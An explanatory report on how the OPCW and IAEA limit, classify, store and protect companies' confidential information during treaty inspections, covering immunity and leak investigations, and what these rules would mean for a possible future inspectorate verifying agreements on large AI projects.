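# Protecting confidential business information held by international inspectorates

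## What inspectors learn about a firm, and who receives it

International inspectorates are the staffs of treaty organisations who check on site whether states keep an agreement. Much of what they inspect belongs to private companies. They visit chemical plants and uranium enrichment plants, and a future treaty could add data centres full of AI chips. Such sites hold information that their owners keep from competitors, and inspectors cannot do their job without seeing some of it. Treaties therefore contain rules on what inspectors may see, how they must keep it and what happens if it leaks.

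The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed of these rules. The treaty has been in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and binds 193 states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Most of the plants it inspects are ordinary commercial ones, which is why people who design treaties on AI often start from the Convention.

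### How a private plant comes under inspection

The Convention covers civilian industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and textile dyes and the immediate precursor of mustard gas. The Convention sorts such chemicals into three lists. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest precursors; Schedule 2 contains precursors with some industrial use, including thiodiglycol; and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large volumes. A further category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

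A dye maker that uses fifteen tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is above the one-tonne reporting threshold, so it must report the plant, the quantities and the purpose to its National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW on behalf of a State Party (a state bound by the treaty) and its firms. The National Authority then sends a declaration to the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. The firm has no official channel of its own to the Secretariat. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) calls the National Authority "the sole official institution entitled to share information with the Secretariat".

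The plant is also open to inspection above ten tonnes. The Secretariat picks the site and gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, or five days for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. Government escorts meet the team when it enters the country and stay with it until it leaves. At the plant, managers brief the inspectors, who then walk through the production area, compare stock and production records with the declaration, and may ask for samples. Before leaving, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the escorts and managers. The firm's own government receives the final report for comment before the Director-General does, and so reads everything the inspectors formally report about the firm.

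The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 States Parties in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at other chemical production facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 plants. How much a visit exposes depends a good deal on the type of plant. In 2024, when there were also 200 industry inspections, 42 Schedule 2 visits took 755 inspector-days, or about 18 per visit, while 137 visits to other chemical production facilities took 1,141, or about eight per visit (OPCW, 2025).

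The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026, but it is doubtful whether it will complete them all. The Director-General warned in March that travel costs and security might prevent it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because of unpaid American dues. She also told staff that operational activities would pause in December, according to *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel). She named training programmes and missions to Syria, and it is unclear how many plant visits will be dropped as well.

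### What the firm has to lose

Confidential business information is commercial or technical information that a firm keeps secret and whose disclosure would harm it or help a rival. A trade secret is a narrower legal category. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, the law protects information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The temperature, pressure and catalyst that give a dye maker a better yield than its competitors are a textbook trade secret, and a customer list with prices and volumes often qualifies too. A plan to close a production line next spring is confidential business information, but a court might not treat it as a trade secret.

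Verification gives inspectors commercial information they did not come to collect. To check that no thiodiglycol is missing, they add up the plant's purchases, stocks and consumption, and compare the total with the product shipped. The same calculation reveals the yield. If they trace the product further, to rule out a sale to a weapons programme, they also see the customer list. A rival could use the yield to work out the firm's costs, and the customer list to offer its customers lower prices.

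### What an AI inspectorate would want to see

No international AI inspectorate exists as of December 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussion, and more than 30 countries backed a declaration in September that urged states to explore whether a new AI institution is needed, as Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recounts. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

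The United States and China have discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is Washington's current term for AI). Days later the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Any account of AI inspections therefore has to rely on proposals.

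The fullest of these is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND. It considers rules on very large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of specialised chips for several months, and divides the verifier's job in two. Inspectors must confirm that the work a firm declares is what the firm says it is, and that there is no undeclared work elsewhere. The first task requires information about models, training data and code. The second requires a count of chips and data centres, and some check that the known chips did only what the firm declared. The paper suggests using logs from the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and power meters.

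In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new organisation with an institutional structure modelled on the OPCW's. It would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports and cloud-use patterns, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

The table sets out the main kinds of data, roughly from the least to the most sensitive.

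| Data | Use to an inspector | Gain to a rival firm | Gain to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Confirm that no computing capacity is missing from the declaration | The likely size of the next training run; leverage in bidding for scarce chips | An estimate of national AI capacity; a list of sites to sabotage |
| Power logs | Check that declared work accounts for the energy used | When training runs begin and end, and how efficiently the firm uses its chips | The timing of major projects; the load pattern of a critical site |
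| Network logs | Check that the chips did only the declared work | Hints of the model's size and how the firm splits it across chips | The same, and a map for a cyberattack |
| Evaluation results | Confirm that the firm tested a model and that it stayed within a limit | Strengths, weaknesses and probable release plans | Which models help with hacking or weapons, and which safeguards fail |
| Training code and data | Confirm that the firm built the model as declared | Methods that cost the firm years of experiments | Better models from fewer chips, which weakens export controls |
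| Model weights | Run tests on the model itself | The finished product without the cost of training it | The full capability, for military or intelligence use |

The order is rough, and two of the rows could rank higher or lower. Network logs are fairly harmless if they record only how much data passed between which machines. A tap that records the content is riskier, because in common training set-ups the chips constantly send each other pieces of the model, and a complete recording may contain the weights.

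Evaluation results lose most of their value once a model is on sale and anyone can test it, but a working method for bypassing its safeguards stays valuable until the firm fixes the flaw. Such a finding can hurt the firm even when it reaches only the firm's own government. In June 2026, after concern about a reported bypass, a US directive required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update reports.

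### Why copied weights differ from a copied flow diagram

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are at the bottom of the table because whoever copies them has the model. The nearest equivalent in the chemical industry is a process flow diagram, which shows a plant's vessels and pipes and the conditions in each. A competitor who steals one still has to build the plant, get permits and raw materials, and find operators who know what the diagram leaves out. That takes years and a lot of money, and others can see it happening. The victim has time to find out and go to court, where a judge can order the plant to stop operating.

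A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief can have it working within days, using some software and a small fraction of the AI chips needed to train it. Further training can remove the safeguards that the developer built in.

Once model weights leave the provider's control, they "cannot be recalled", as Biometric Update puts it, and people can copy them onto machines in countries where no court will help. Nobody can recall a leaked flow diagram either, because people do not unlearn what they have read, but a court can still act against the factory that uses it.

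A good chemical process may earn money for decades, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months. Stolen model weights therefore lose commercial value quickly. The harm to security probably fades more slowly, because a model that can break into computer networks can still do so after its successor goes on sale.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification without adequate restraint "could compromise sensitive information", and look for technical designs that let inspectors get answers about a model's weights without ever holding a copy.

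### The direct route and the state route

Where the data go matters as much as what they contain. A treaty could send them along either of two paths:

> Direct route: firm → international body → member states
>
> State route: firm → the firm's own government → international body → member states

Much less information is usually passed on at the last step than at the first, and it may be only a finding that a state has kept the rules. When information goes through the firm's government, the government can check the data, add up the figures of several firms or hold details back before anything goes abroad. But the government then holds the information too, and has its own uses for it in export control, competition law or intelligence. Sending the information directly to the inspectorate avoids that extra copy, but leaves the firm to deal alone with an organisation in which its government has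 one vote among many.

The OPCW learns about firms both through governments and, effectively, from the firms directly. Firms' declarations reach it through their governments. During a visit, inspectors see the firm's equipment and read its records themselves, though a government escort is present.

An agreement between two powers might have no international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that bilateral ones relied on inspectors from the other party in 95% of cases. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An American–Chinese AI treaty that followed this pattern would give a firm's data directly to the rival government's employees.

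### Who might leak

An inspectorate's own staff are one of three recurring sources of leaks. An inspector can sell a document, but can also do damage by taking a job in the industry and remembering what they learned. The OPCW limits its inspectors' tenure to seven years, so they eventually need another employer. The pull of industry jobs would be far stronger for AI inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million, and they expect AI companies to try to hire the inspectors.

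Another member state is the second possible source of a leak. The treaty entitles it to receive some information, which under the Chemical Weapons Convention includes other states' declarations, subject to the OPCW's handling rules. It can pass what it learns to its own companies or intelligence services. It may also pressure one of its citizens who works for the inspectorate.

Intruders may also steal the data, usually over a network. Between its meetings of October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and detected one advanced malware campaign of a kind that could have given access to confidential files. When data pass through a government, intruders can also target that government's systems.

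The firm's own systems are a target whether or not a treaty exists. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the commentator Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. He offers no evidence there for this suspicion, but if he is right, weights are leaking from firms before any inspectorate holds a copy.

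## How the OPCW and the IAEA collect, classify and store company secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention's secrecy rules start by limiting what inspectors collect, because an inspectorate cannot leak information it does not have. The basic rules are in the OPCW's 23-paragraph *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). The OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, which the States Parties adopted in 1997 and have since amended, adds the detail; OPCW (2017) is the revised text. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has shorter rules and shares much less with its member states.

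### What inspectors may see and take away

Paragraph 1 of the Annex limits the OPCW to the minimum of information that it needs for its work. Paragraph 8 likewise allows individual inspectors to ask only for what their mandate requires, and bars them from recording things they come across by chance that have no bearing on the treaty. For example, an inspector who walks past a pilot line for a new pigment while counting drums of thiodiglycol must leave the pigment out of the notebook. This keeps the secret out of the OPCW's files, but the inspector may still remember it.

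The minimum depends on the plant. A facility agreement, a written arrangement for one site, can define it in advance. Under paragraph 16, the agreement must specify which areas inspectors may enter, what they may do there, how they take and analyse samples, which records they may consult, which instruments they may use and where confidential papers are kept on site. The Convention normally requires such an agreement for plants that handle Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. Schedule 3 plants and other chemical production facilities have one only if the government asks for it, and most industry inspections take place at these plants. Many firms therefore probably have no agreement to cite when a team arrives. In that case, the OPCW policy relies on consultation during the visit, and the team should encourage the government's representatives to specify how sensitive each item is.

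Under paragraph 13, governments may take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect the firm, as long as they still demonstrate compliance. They may also point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Inspectors must consider proposals for protecting these at any stage of the visit, but they do not have to accept them. If the inspectors still think, after full consultation, that some information bears on compliance, the government cannot keep it out of the preliminary findings.

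Under the Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection at almost any site in that country. The inspected state may use managed access, which places agreed limits on the inspection to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Site staff can cover a control panel, clear papers from offices, log off computers, or insist that samples be tested only for chemicals on the treaty's lists. If the inspected state agrees, the accusing state may send one of its government employees as an observer. Under the policy, the accusing state is responsible for protecting whatever its observer learns.

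Before inspectors leave a plant, the government receives a list and copies of the material they are taking away. The policy presumes that anything not on the list is irrelevant, and the inspectors must return it or destroy it under the government's supervision. The policy also counts dust, clothing and equipment as possible sources of information, because a laboratory could identify a catalyst from dust on a boot. Inspectors may have to change their clothes, clean their instruments or leave behind a detachable part that has recorded something confidential. As a last resort, they leave the whole instrument at the plant.

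The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the Technical Secretariat must put these facts into a less sensitive form before it sends the report to anyone other than the inspected state.

### Who may read the files

Under paragraph 2(e), the most detailed papers can stay at the plant instead of going to The Hague. Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for that plant may be locked up there for the next visit. The Secretariat stores the rest securely on its own premises or, in some cases, leaves it with the National Authority. As far as effective verification allows, it must also keep its files in a form that does not directly identify the plant, so it uses codes. A code hides less if the process is uncommon. If a country has only one producer of a certain dye, anyone in the trade who reads the file will recognise the firm.

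Secretariat staff receive confidential information only if they need it for their work. Each job description specifies what the post requires, and seniority alone does not entitle anyone to see a file. Under the OPCW policy, the Secretariat records who has had access to each item, with the date and time. Access to the most sensitive category requires written authorisation for each person, case by case. Anyone who wants to copy such a document normally needs the consent of another, senior official, and each copy is numbered. An insider with legitimate access could still take a document, but investigators could use the records to narrow down the suspects.

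The OPCW also gives a government at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that government's territory. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed designation serves this purpose, and the Convention lets the government refuse them. The Annex gives governments no explicit right to refuse office staff. A state that distrusts a rival's nationals can therefore keep them from inspecting its plants more easily than it can keep them from seeing confidential information held at the OPCW.

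Every staff member signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. Paragraph 7 of the Annex also forbids the Director-General, inspectors and other staff from disclosing confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave, and this duty has no end date. Once the signed agreement expires, the firm has to rely on the treaty alone. Five years is a short time to protect a good chemical process, but most AI models would probably lose their commercial value sooner. How well either duty protects secrets in practice depends partly on immunity, which shields the OPCW and its staff from national courts.

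### The three levels of classification

Part V of the OPCW policy sorts confidential information into three levels. Whoever classifies an item must weigh how much its disclosure could harm a state, a firm, an individual or the Convention, and how much advantage it could give others, including rival firms.

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the Convention or to the interests of a state, firm or individual | Routine confidential letters between governments and the Secretariat; general reports on verification; declarations, if the state chooses this level |
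| Protected | May cause them substantial damage | Unpublished information on production processes; general information on costs and sales; inspection reports; facility agreements; declarations, if the state chooses this level |
| Highly Protected | Would cause them serious damage, from the point of view of national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis; process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; customer lists with quantities; declarations, if the state chooses this level |

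The tests leave a lot to judgement. "Substantial" and "serious" damage are hard to tell apart in the abstract, and there is no threshold in money or market share. The examples are probably more useful to an official labelling a document, but they are only illustrations, and a state may depart from them.

When there is doubt, the stricter level applies. An inspector who receives unlabelled sensitive information must treat it as Highly Protected until the government specifies otherwise. The same applies to sensitive information unrelated to the treaty, since inspectors were never meant to have it. A document that the Secretariat writes takes at least the level of its most sensitive source. For example, if an official calculates the dye maker's yield from Highly Protected figures, the memo with the result is also Highly Protected. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an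 end date.

Information below these three levels is not public either, and the OPCW must clear it separately before releasing it. This information now has its own label, "OPCW OFFICIAL". The Deputy Director-General announced the label in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) and said that the procedures for the three existing levels would not change.

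### One plant's papers

The dye maker has a process flow diagram, a customer list and an annual declaration, and each has a different fate.

The process flow diagram is one of the policy's examples of Highly Protected information. Inspectors may need it to see where thiodiglycol enters the process and where someone could draw it off. They usually study it at the plant, and it then goes back into a locked cabinet. As long as it stays at the plant, the Secretariat does not formally classify it, but the team must still handle it as if it were Highly Protected. The plant's facility agreement should specify the classification level as far as possible, to avoid disputes during the visit.

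The customer list is also Highly Protected if it names buyers and gives the quantity sold to each. A general statement about the firm's sales would more likely be Protected. Inspectors' use of the list depends as much on its relevance to their task as on its classification. Inspectors who have to trace a shipment may use the list and report the facts that bear on compliance. If they only see it on a desk while looking for stock records, they must not record or discuss its contents, even within the team.

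The National Authority chooses which of the three labels to give the annual declaration. If it chooses Highly Protected because the declaration contains the plant's quantities, the Secretariat must follow its strictest rules on storage and copying, and record how many copies it has made and who has them. The label does not reduce the number of governments that may read the document, however. Under paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW Annex, the Secretariat routinely provides declarations to the other States Parties so that each can assure itself that the rest are keeping the treaty, and the policy makes it explicit that a classification does not prevent this. Any of the other 192 governments can ask for the declaration and learn where the plant is, how much thiodiglycol it handles and for what purpose.

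Far more officials therefore see the declaration than see the flow diagram or the customer list. A competitor would much rather have either of those, so routine circulation of the declaration does limited harm, but a rival can still learn something from another firm's annual quantities.

Governments that receive a declaration must protect it at least as well as their own information of comparable sensitivity. Its security depends on the least careful ministry that holds a copy, but the OPCW has only a weak check on whether governments comply. The Director-General may ask a government how it handles OPCW information, and the government must provide details, but the policy requires little more than confirmation that the government's standards are adequate.

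### What the firm cannot decide

Firms cannot classify information themselves under these rules. Under paragraph 2(a) of the Annex, information is confidential if the State Party designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention. The policy also requires the Director-General to consider damage to a commercial firm. A firm that wants a higher classification must persuade its National Authority or hope that the Director-General agrees.

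The state can also remove protection. If it asks the Secretariat to lower the classification of information it supplied, the Secretariat must do so, though the Director-General may first consult the state about the consequences. Paragraph 2(c) also permits the release of any information with the express consent of the state to which it refers. Neither text requires anyone to ask the firm, and any right the firm has to object comes from national law.

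This arrangement benefits a firm that trusts its government. Neither the Secretariat nor another member state can lower the classification of information that the firm's state has supplied without that state's written consent. Releasing the information outside the OPCW and its member governments normally requires that consent too, although the state may not withhold it to escape its treaty obligations. The classification system is of little help to a firm that fears its own government most.

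### What the IAEA promises

The IAEA's staff had a duty of secrecy decades before the OPCW existed. Article VII.F of the Agency's Statute, which came into force in 1957, forbids the Director General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their official duties. The prohibition is subject to their responsibilities to the Agency, so an inspector can still report to superiors.

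The Agency's later safeguards documents apply this duty to inspections. Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the main texts. Under the 1965 system, staff may pass on a commercial secret only to the Director General and to colleagues he has authorised to receive it because of their safeguards duties. The 1972 model agreement, on which states without nuclear weapons base their agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires the Agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

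The IAEA differs most from the OPCW in paragraph 5 of the model agreement. The Agency may not publish what it learns or communicate it to any state, organisation or person, with two narrow exceptions. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, on which some member states sit, and to staff who need it, but only as far as its safeguards work requires. It may also publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The paragraph has no equivalent of the OPCW's routine circulation of declarations.

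Like the OPCW, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum of information it needs. Under paragraph 8 of the model agreement, a state can ask the Agency to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises. The state then does not have to send the drawings to the Agency's headquarters in Vienna, but must keep them available for further examination. As at the OPCW, the state makes this choice, so a plant owner who thinks a drawing is too sensitive to send has to convince the government first.

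The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors access to more places and information, and added further protections. At the end of 2025 it was in force for 144 states and for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear organisation. Under Article 7, a state can request managed access, which limits what inspectors can see, to protect commercially sensitive information, meet safety or security requirements, or stop the spread of information that would help someone build a weapon. The limits may not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site. A state may also tell the Agency in advance where it expects to need them.

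Some governments plan how to manage access and protect information before any inspector arrives. The documents for the U.S. Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* include a supplementary arrangement that lists some of the measures the United States intended to use to manage access and protect information of direct national security significance. The list was deliberately incomplete, so the United States could use other measures as well.

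Article 14 of the Protocol covers equipment that sends data to headquarters with no inspector present, which an AI inspectorate would probably also need. The state must permit and protect these transmissions, and the arrangements must take account of commercially sensitive information. Baker and colleagues consider logs from AI chips and taps on network cables, which would raise the same problem with far more data.

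Article 15 of the Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" for confidential information. The regime must cover how staff handle the information, their conditions of employment and the procedure after a suspected breach. The Board approves the regime and reviews it from time to time. The Protocol contains no classification levels, no fixed term for secrecy agreements and no 30-day notice before office staff receive access. The chemical treaty includes the fixed term and the notice in its own text, where they are harder to change. The IAEA's approach is more flexible, but a firm learns much less from the Protocol than from the chemical treaty about who will see its papers.

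### The compromise over centrifuge plants

General promises of secrecy were not enough for the owners of centrifuge plants. These plants enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in many machines, piped together in groups called cascades. The machines' design is a valuable commercial secret and could help another country make a bomb. Inspectors still have good reason to enter the cascade halls. They can measure the declared uranium entering and leaving a plant from outside the halls, but an operator might feed in undeclared uranium or change the pipework to produce material for weapons.

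*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disputes over access to sensitive areas and other basic questions delayed agreement on a model approach for more than a decade. In November 1980 six holders of centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) began to work on one with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom. After two and a half years, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984), they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas of commercial plants, which meant that inspectors would enter the halls only a limited number of times, but without advance warning.

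Brief, infrequent and unannounced visits make sense for both sides. Changes to pipework take time to hide, so a brief visit can reveal a lot if the operator does not know when it will come. Fewer visits also give inspectors fewer chances to study the machines. The compromise still exposes some secrets, and it relies on deterrence between visits because nobody from the Agency is in the hall most of the time.

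Agreement was hard to reach even among allies. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment business under the Treaty of Almelo, but Walker's study of government archives shows that they struggled to agree on a common position during the project's first year. By late 1981 the British and West German governments feared that, contrary to their own positions, the Dutch government would make a separate arrangement with the inspectorates for the plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands. A British or German partner in the business thus had reason to worry about what the Dutch government would let inspectors see there. AI companies with data centres in several countries could face the same difficulty.

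Walker concedes that the partnership may have slowed agreement on safeguards for Almelo, but thinks the joint enterprise and the limited-access approach together were worth more than a separate Dutch deal. Bargaining continued after the project's report. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American government laboratory, a former negotiator recalls that he was negotiating the Hexapartite arrangements in 1985.

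### Why the OPCW shares more than the IAEA

The OPCW and the IAEA have similar rules on limiting the information they collect, leaving papers on site and preventing staff from disclosing secrets. They differ on what member states should see, apparently because they differ on who judges compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each state the means to check on the others, and the OPCW policy describes states' need for declarations as "unconditional". Under IAEA safeguards, states rely more heavily on the Agency to examine the evidence and judge compliance.

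The nature of the secrets probably matters too. If the IAEA sent centrifuge drawings to every member, it would spread the capability it exists to contain. Circulating a dye maker's annual use of thiodiglycol is less risky, because the figure would give a foreign government little help with a chemical weapon.

Much AI data, especially model weights, resembles the nuclear case. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes that AI companies privately submit inventories of their data-centre hardware to a central verification authority, following the example of states' confidential declarations to the IAEA. She expects that confidentiality would make companies more willing to take part, but considers the idea hard to realise for now because no authority has the power to demand such reports.

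Under OPCW-style rules, every member government could obtain the same inventory, whatever its confidentiality label. IAEA-style rules would prevent this, but the United States and China would then have to accept the inspectorate's conclusions about each other without seeing most of the underlying data.

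## Immunity, investigation and the Confidentiality Commission

A firm can call the police or go to court if an employee sells its secrets, but immunity may prevent both if the seller is an OPCW inspector. The Director-General, who employs the inspector, decides how to investigate and whether a court may hear the case. A government dissatisfied with the result, but not the firm itself, can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, the OPCW's 20-member body for settling disputes about breaches of confidentiality.

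### What immunity covers

Inspectors have immunity so that the state they are inspecting cannot put pressure on them. Without it, a government with something to hide might arrest an inspector on an invented charge or get a court to seize the team's notes. Article VIII of the Convention grants OPCW staff the immunities they need to work independently and leaves most of the details to agreements with individual states. But for verification, it refers to Part II of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Under Part II, inspectors have immunity "for the sake of this Convention and not for the personal benefit" of the inspectors themselves.

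The Annex gives inspectors much the same protection that diplomats have under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. During a mission, the inspected state may not arrest or detain them, prosecute them for any crime or make them give evidence in court. Its courts can hear civil claims against them only in a few private matters. The police may not search the team's rooms or read its papers. Samples and approved equipment are also inviolable, subject to the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules.

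The police therefore cannot open an inspector's briefcase, even if a manager at the dye plant thinks the inspector has slipped an extra page into it. The government does have some control over what leaves the country. It receives a list and copies of the material the team takes away, and its officials may check the team's equipment at the border, with inspectors present, to make sure it is what the OPCW has approved.

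Inspectors' immunity also protects the secrets of the firms they inspect. Under paragraph 12 of the Verification Annex, inspectors' papers and samples remain protected when they fly home through a third country. Customs officers there may not read notes about a dye maker's stocks, for example, even if that country has its own dye industry.

Once the inspector leaves the inspected country, this wide immunity narrows to official acts, for which it is permanent. Including a careless sentence about the dye maker's catalyst in an inspection report would be an official act, so the country's courts could not punish the inspector for it without a waiver. Selling the recipe to a competitor a year later is not part of an inspector's job, so a prosecutor could argue that immunity does not cover the sale. But the inspector learned the recipe on duty, and the OPCW policy assumes that even former staff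 may keep immunity for what they did during their service. A cautious prosecutor would probably still ask the Director-General for a waiver.

An accusing state may send an observer to a challenge inspection. The observer has the same immunity as the inspectors, except that it does not cover samples and equipment. The inspected firm may thus have a rival government's employee on its premises whom the local police cannot arrest. The Annex allows the Director-General to waive the immunity of inspection team members, but does not specify who could waive an observer's.

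A government that suspects an abuse of immunity can consult the Director-General, who must help establish whether an abuse occurred and, if so, prevent another. A government may also object to any inspector at any time without giving a reason. The objection takes effect after 30 days, and a government that has already received notice of an inspection may not use an objection to change that inspection's team.

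### From an allegation to a report

Part IX of the OPCW policy sets out what happens after a suspected leak. A breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, whether or not it was intentional or caused harm. Staff can also violate their duty to protect information without disclosing anything. For example, an inspector who leaves Highly Protected papers in a hotel room violates this duty even if nobody reads them, because this creates a clear risk of disclosure.

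Suppose the dye maker finds its catalyst in a competitor's patent application eight months after an inspection. If a State Party alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. The State Party should make the allegation in writing and, if possible, specify the information, the time and place of the leak, and the damage. The Director-General must also investigate without an allegation if specific facts give reason to believe someone has violated the rules. The suspect may be a member of staff, a government official or another person whom the OPCW has allowed to see the information.

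The Director-General personally directs the inquiry, though a senior official may carry it out. It starts with a preliminary review to determine whether there is a prima facie case, meaning an allegation with enough evidence that, if true, a reasonable person could conclude that someone had violated the rules. The patent application would probably not be enough by itself, because the competitor may have discovered the catalyst independently. The case would be stronger if an inspector who had seen the process now worked for the competitor. If there is no prima facie case, the Director-General may close the inquiry without further discussion with the government that complained. If there is one and it affects a state's interests, the Director-General must notify the Executive Council, the 41 member states that supervise the OPCW between annual conferences.

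Investigators can then examine the OPCW's own records, interview staff in confidence and ask governments for evidence. They can ask governments that had received the leaked document how they handled it and which officials saw it. Staff must answer factual questions about their work, but investigators may not coerce anyone. Governments have to cooperate only "to the extent possible".

Once there is a prima facie case against a serving member of staff, the Director-General can act before the inquiry ends. He or she can withdraw the suspect's duties or access to files, stop their salary or, in a serious case, suspend them. The suspect receives a registered letter giving the reasons and the possible means of appeal. The Director-General has much less power over outsiders. If the evidence points to a government, the Director-General can propose measures to the Executive Council. If it points to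 a company, the Director-General can ask that company's government for help, but the OPCW cannot order a competitor to stop using a secret.

If the inquiry is not complete after three months, the Director-General should send a progress report that explains the delay. It goes to everyone who will receive the full final report, except the suspects. If the obstacles are too great, the Director-General may close the inquiry and ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case.

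The final report has two versions. The full version sets out the facts in detail and goes only to those directly involved, including the accused staff and any government that made the allegation. The other version omits the confidential details, and any State Party may ask for it. If there was a breach, the report must assess how serious it was: whether someone acted deliberately or negligently, which obligations they violated, how much damage they caused or could have caused, and what anyone gained. If there was no breach, the report must clear the accused.

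The Director-General also summarises these findings in an annual report on confidentiality, which must cover alleged breaches and any reported loss of confidential information. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records that the Conference considered the report for 2024 in November 2025, nine months after it was issued. The OPCW has used the inquiry procedure in at least one prominent case, after internal documents about an attack in the Syrian town of Douma were leaked.

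Serving staff who leak confidential information face disciplinary measures under the staff rules, and can appeal. The OPCW has less power over former staff. The Director-General may send a former inspector a written censure, bar them from working for the OPCW again, or take away financial entitlements such as those in its Provident Fund, a savings scheme for staff. Losing those savings could hurt a retired chemist, but someone who has moved to a well-paid job in industry has little to fear from a censure or a ban on rehiring. The possibility of a criminal trial is probably a stronger deterrent to serious leaks by former inspectors.

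### When a court can take over

A national court may be unable to try a member of staff unless the Director-General waives their immunity. Paragraph 20 of the OPCW Confidentiality Annex allows a waiver after a serious breach. The Verification Annex adds a general test for inspectors, under which the Director-General must think that immunity would impede the course of justice and that a waiver would not harm the Convention's operation. The waiver must also be express, so nobody can infer one from the Director-General's silence or cooperation with the police.

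The OPCW policy is stricter. The Director-General may consider waiving immunity only if the breach was serious, the inquiry has established who was individually responsible, and someone has suffered damage from the breach. Even then, the Director-General does not have to grant the waiver. Confidential consultations on which country's courts could hear the case should accompany the decision. The Director-General should also check whether the staff member's secrecy agreement would help in court.

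In the dye maker's case, the OPCW's access records might show that five people had opened the catalyst file. If the inquiry cannot find out which of them leaked the information, the Director-General may not waive anyone's immunity. The requirement of damage could be just as hard to meet. An AI firm might discover that an inspector had copied its model weights but that no one had yet used the copy. The firm would regard this as a disaster, but it could not point to a lost customer or a rival product.

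A staff member may appeal against a decision to waive immunity. The policy mentions no corresponding appeal against a refusal.

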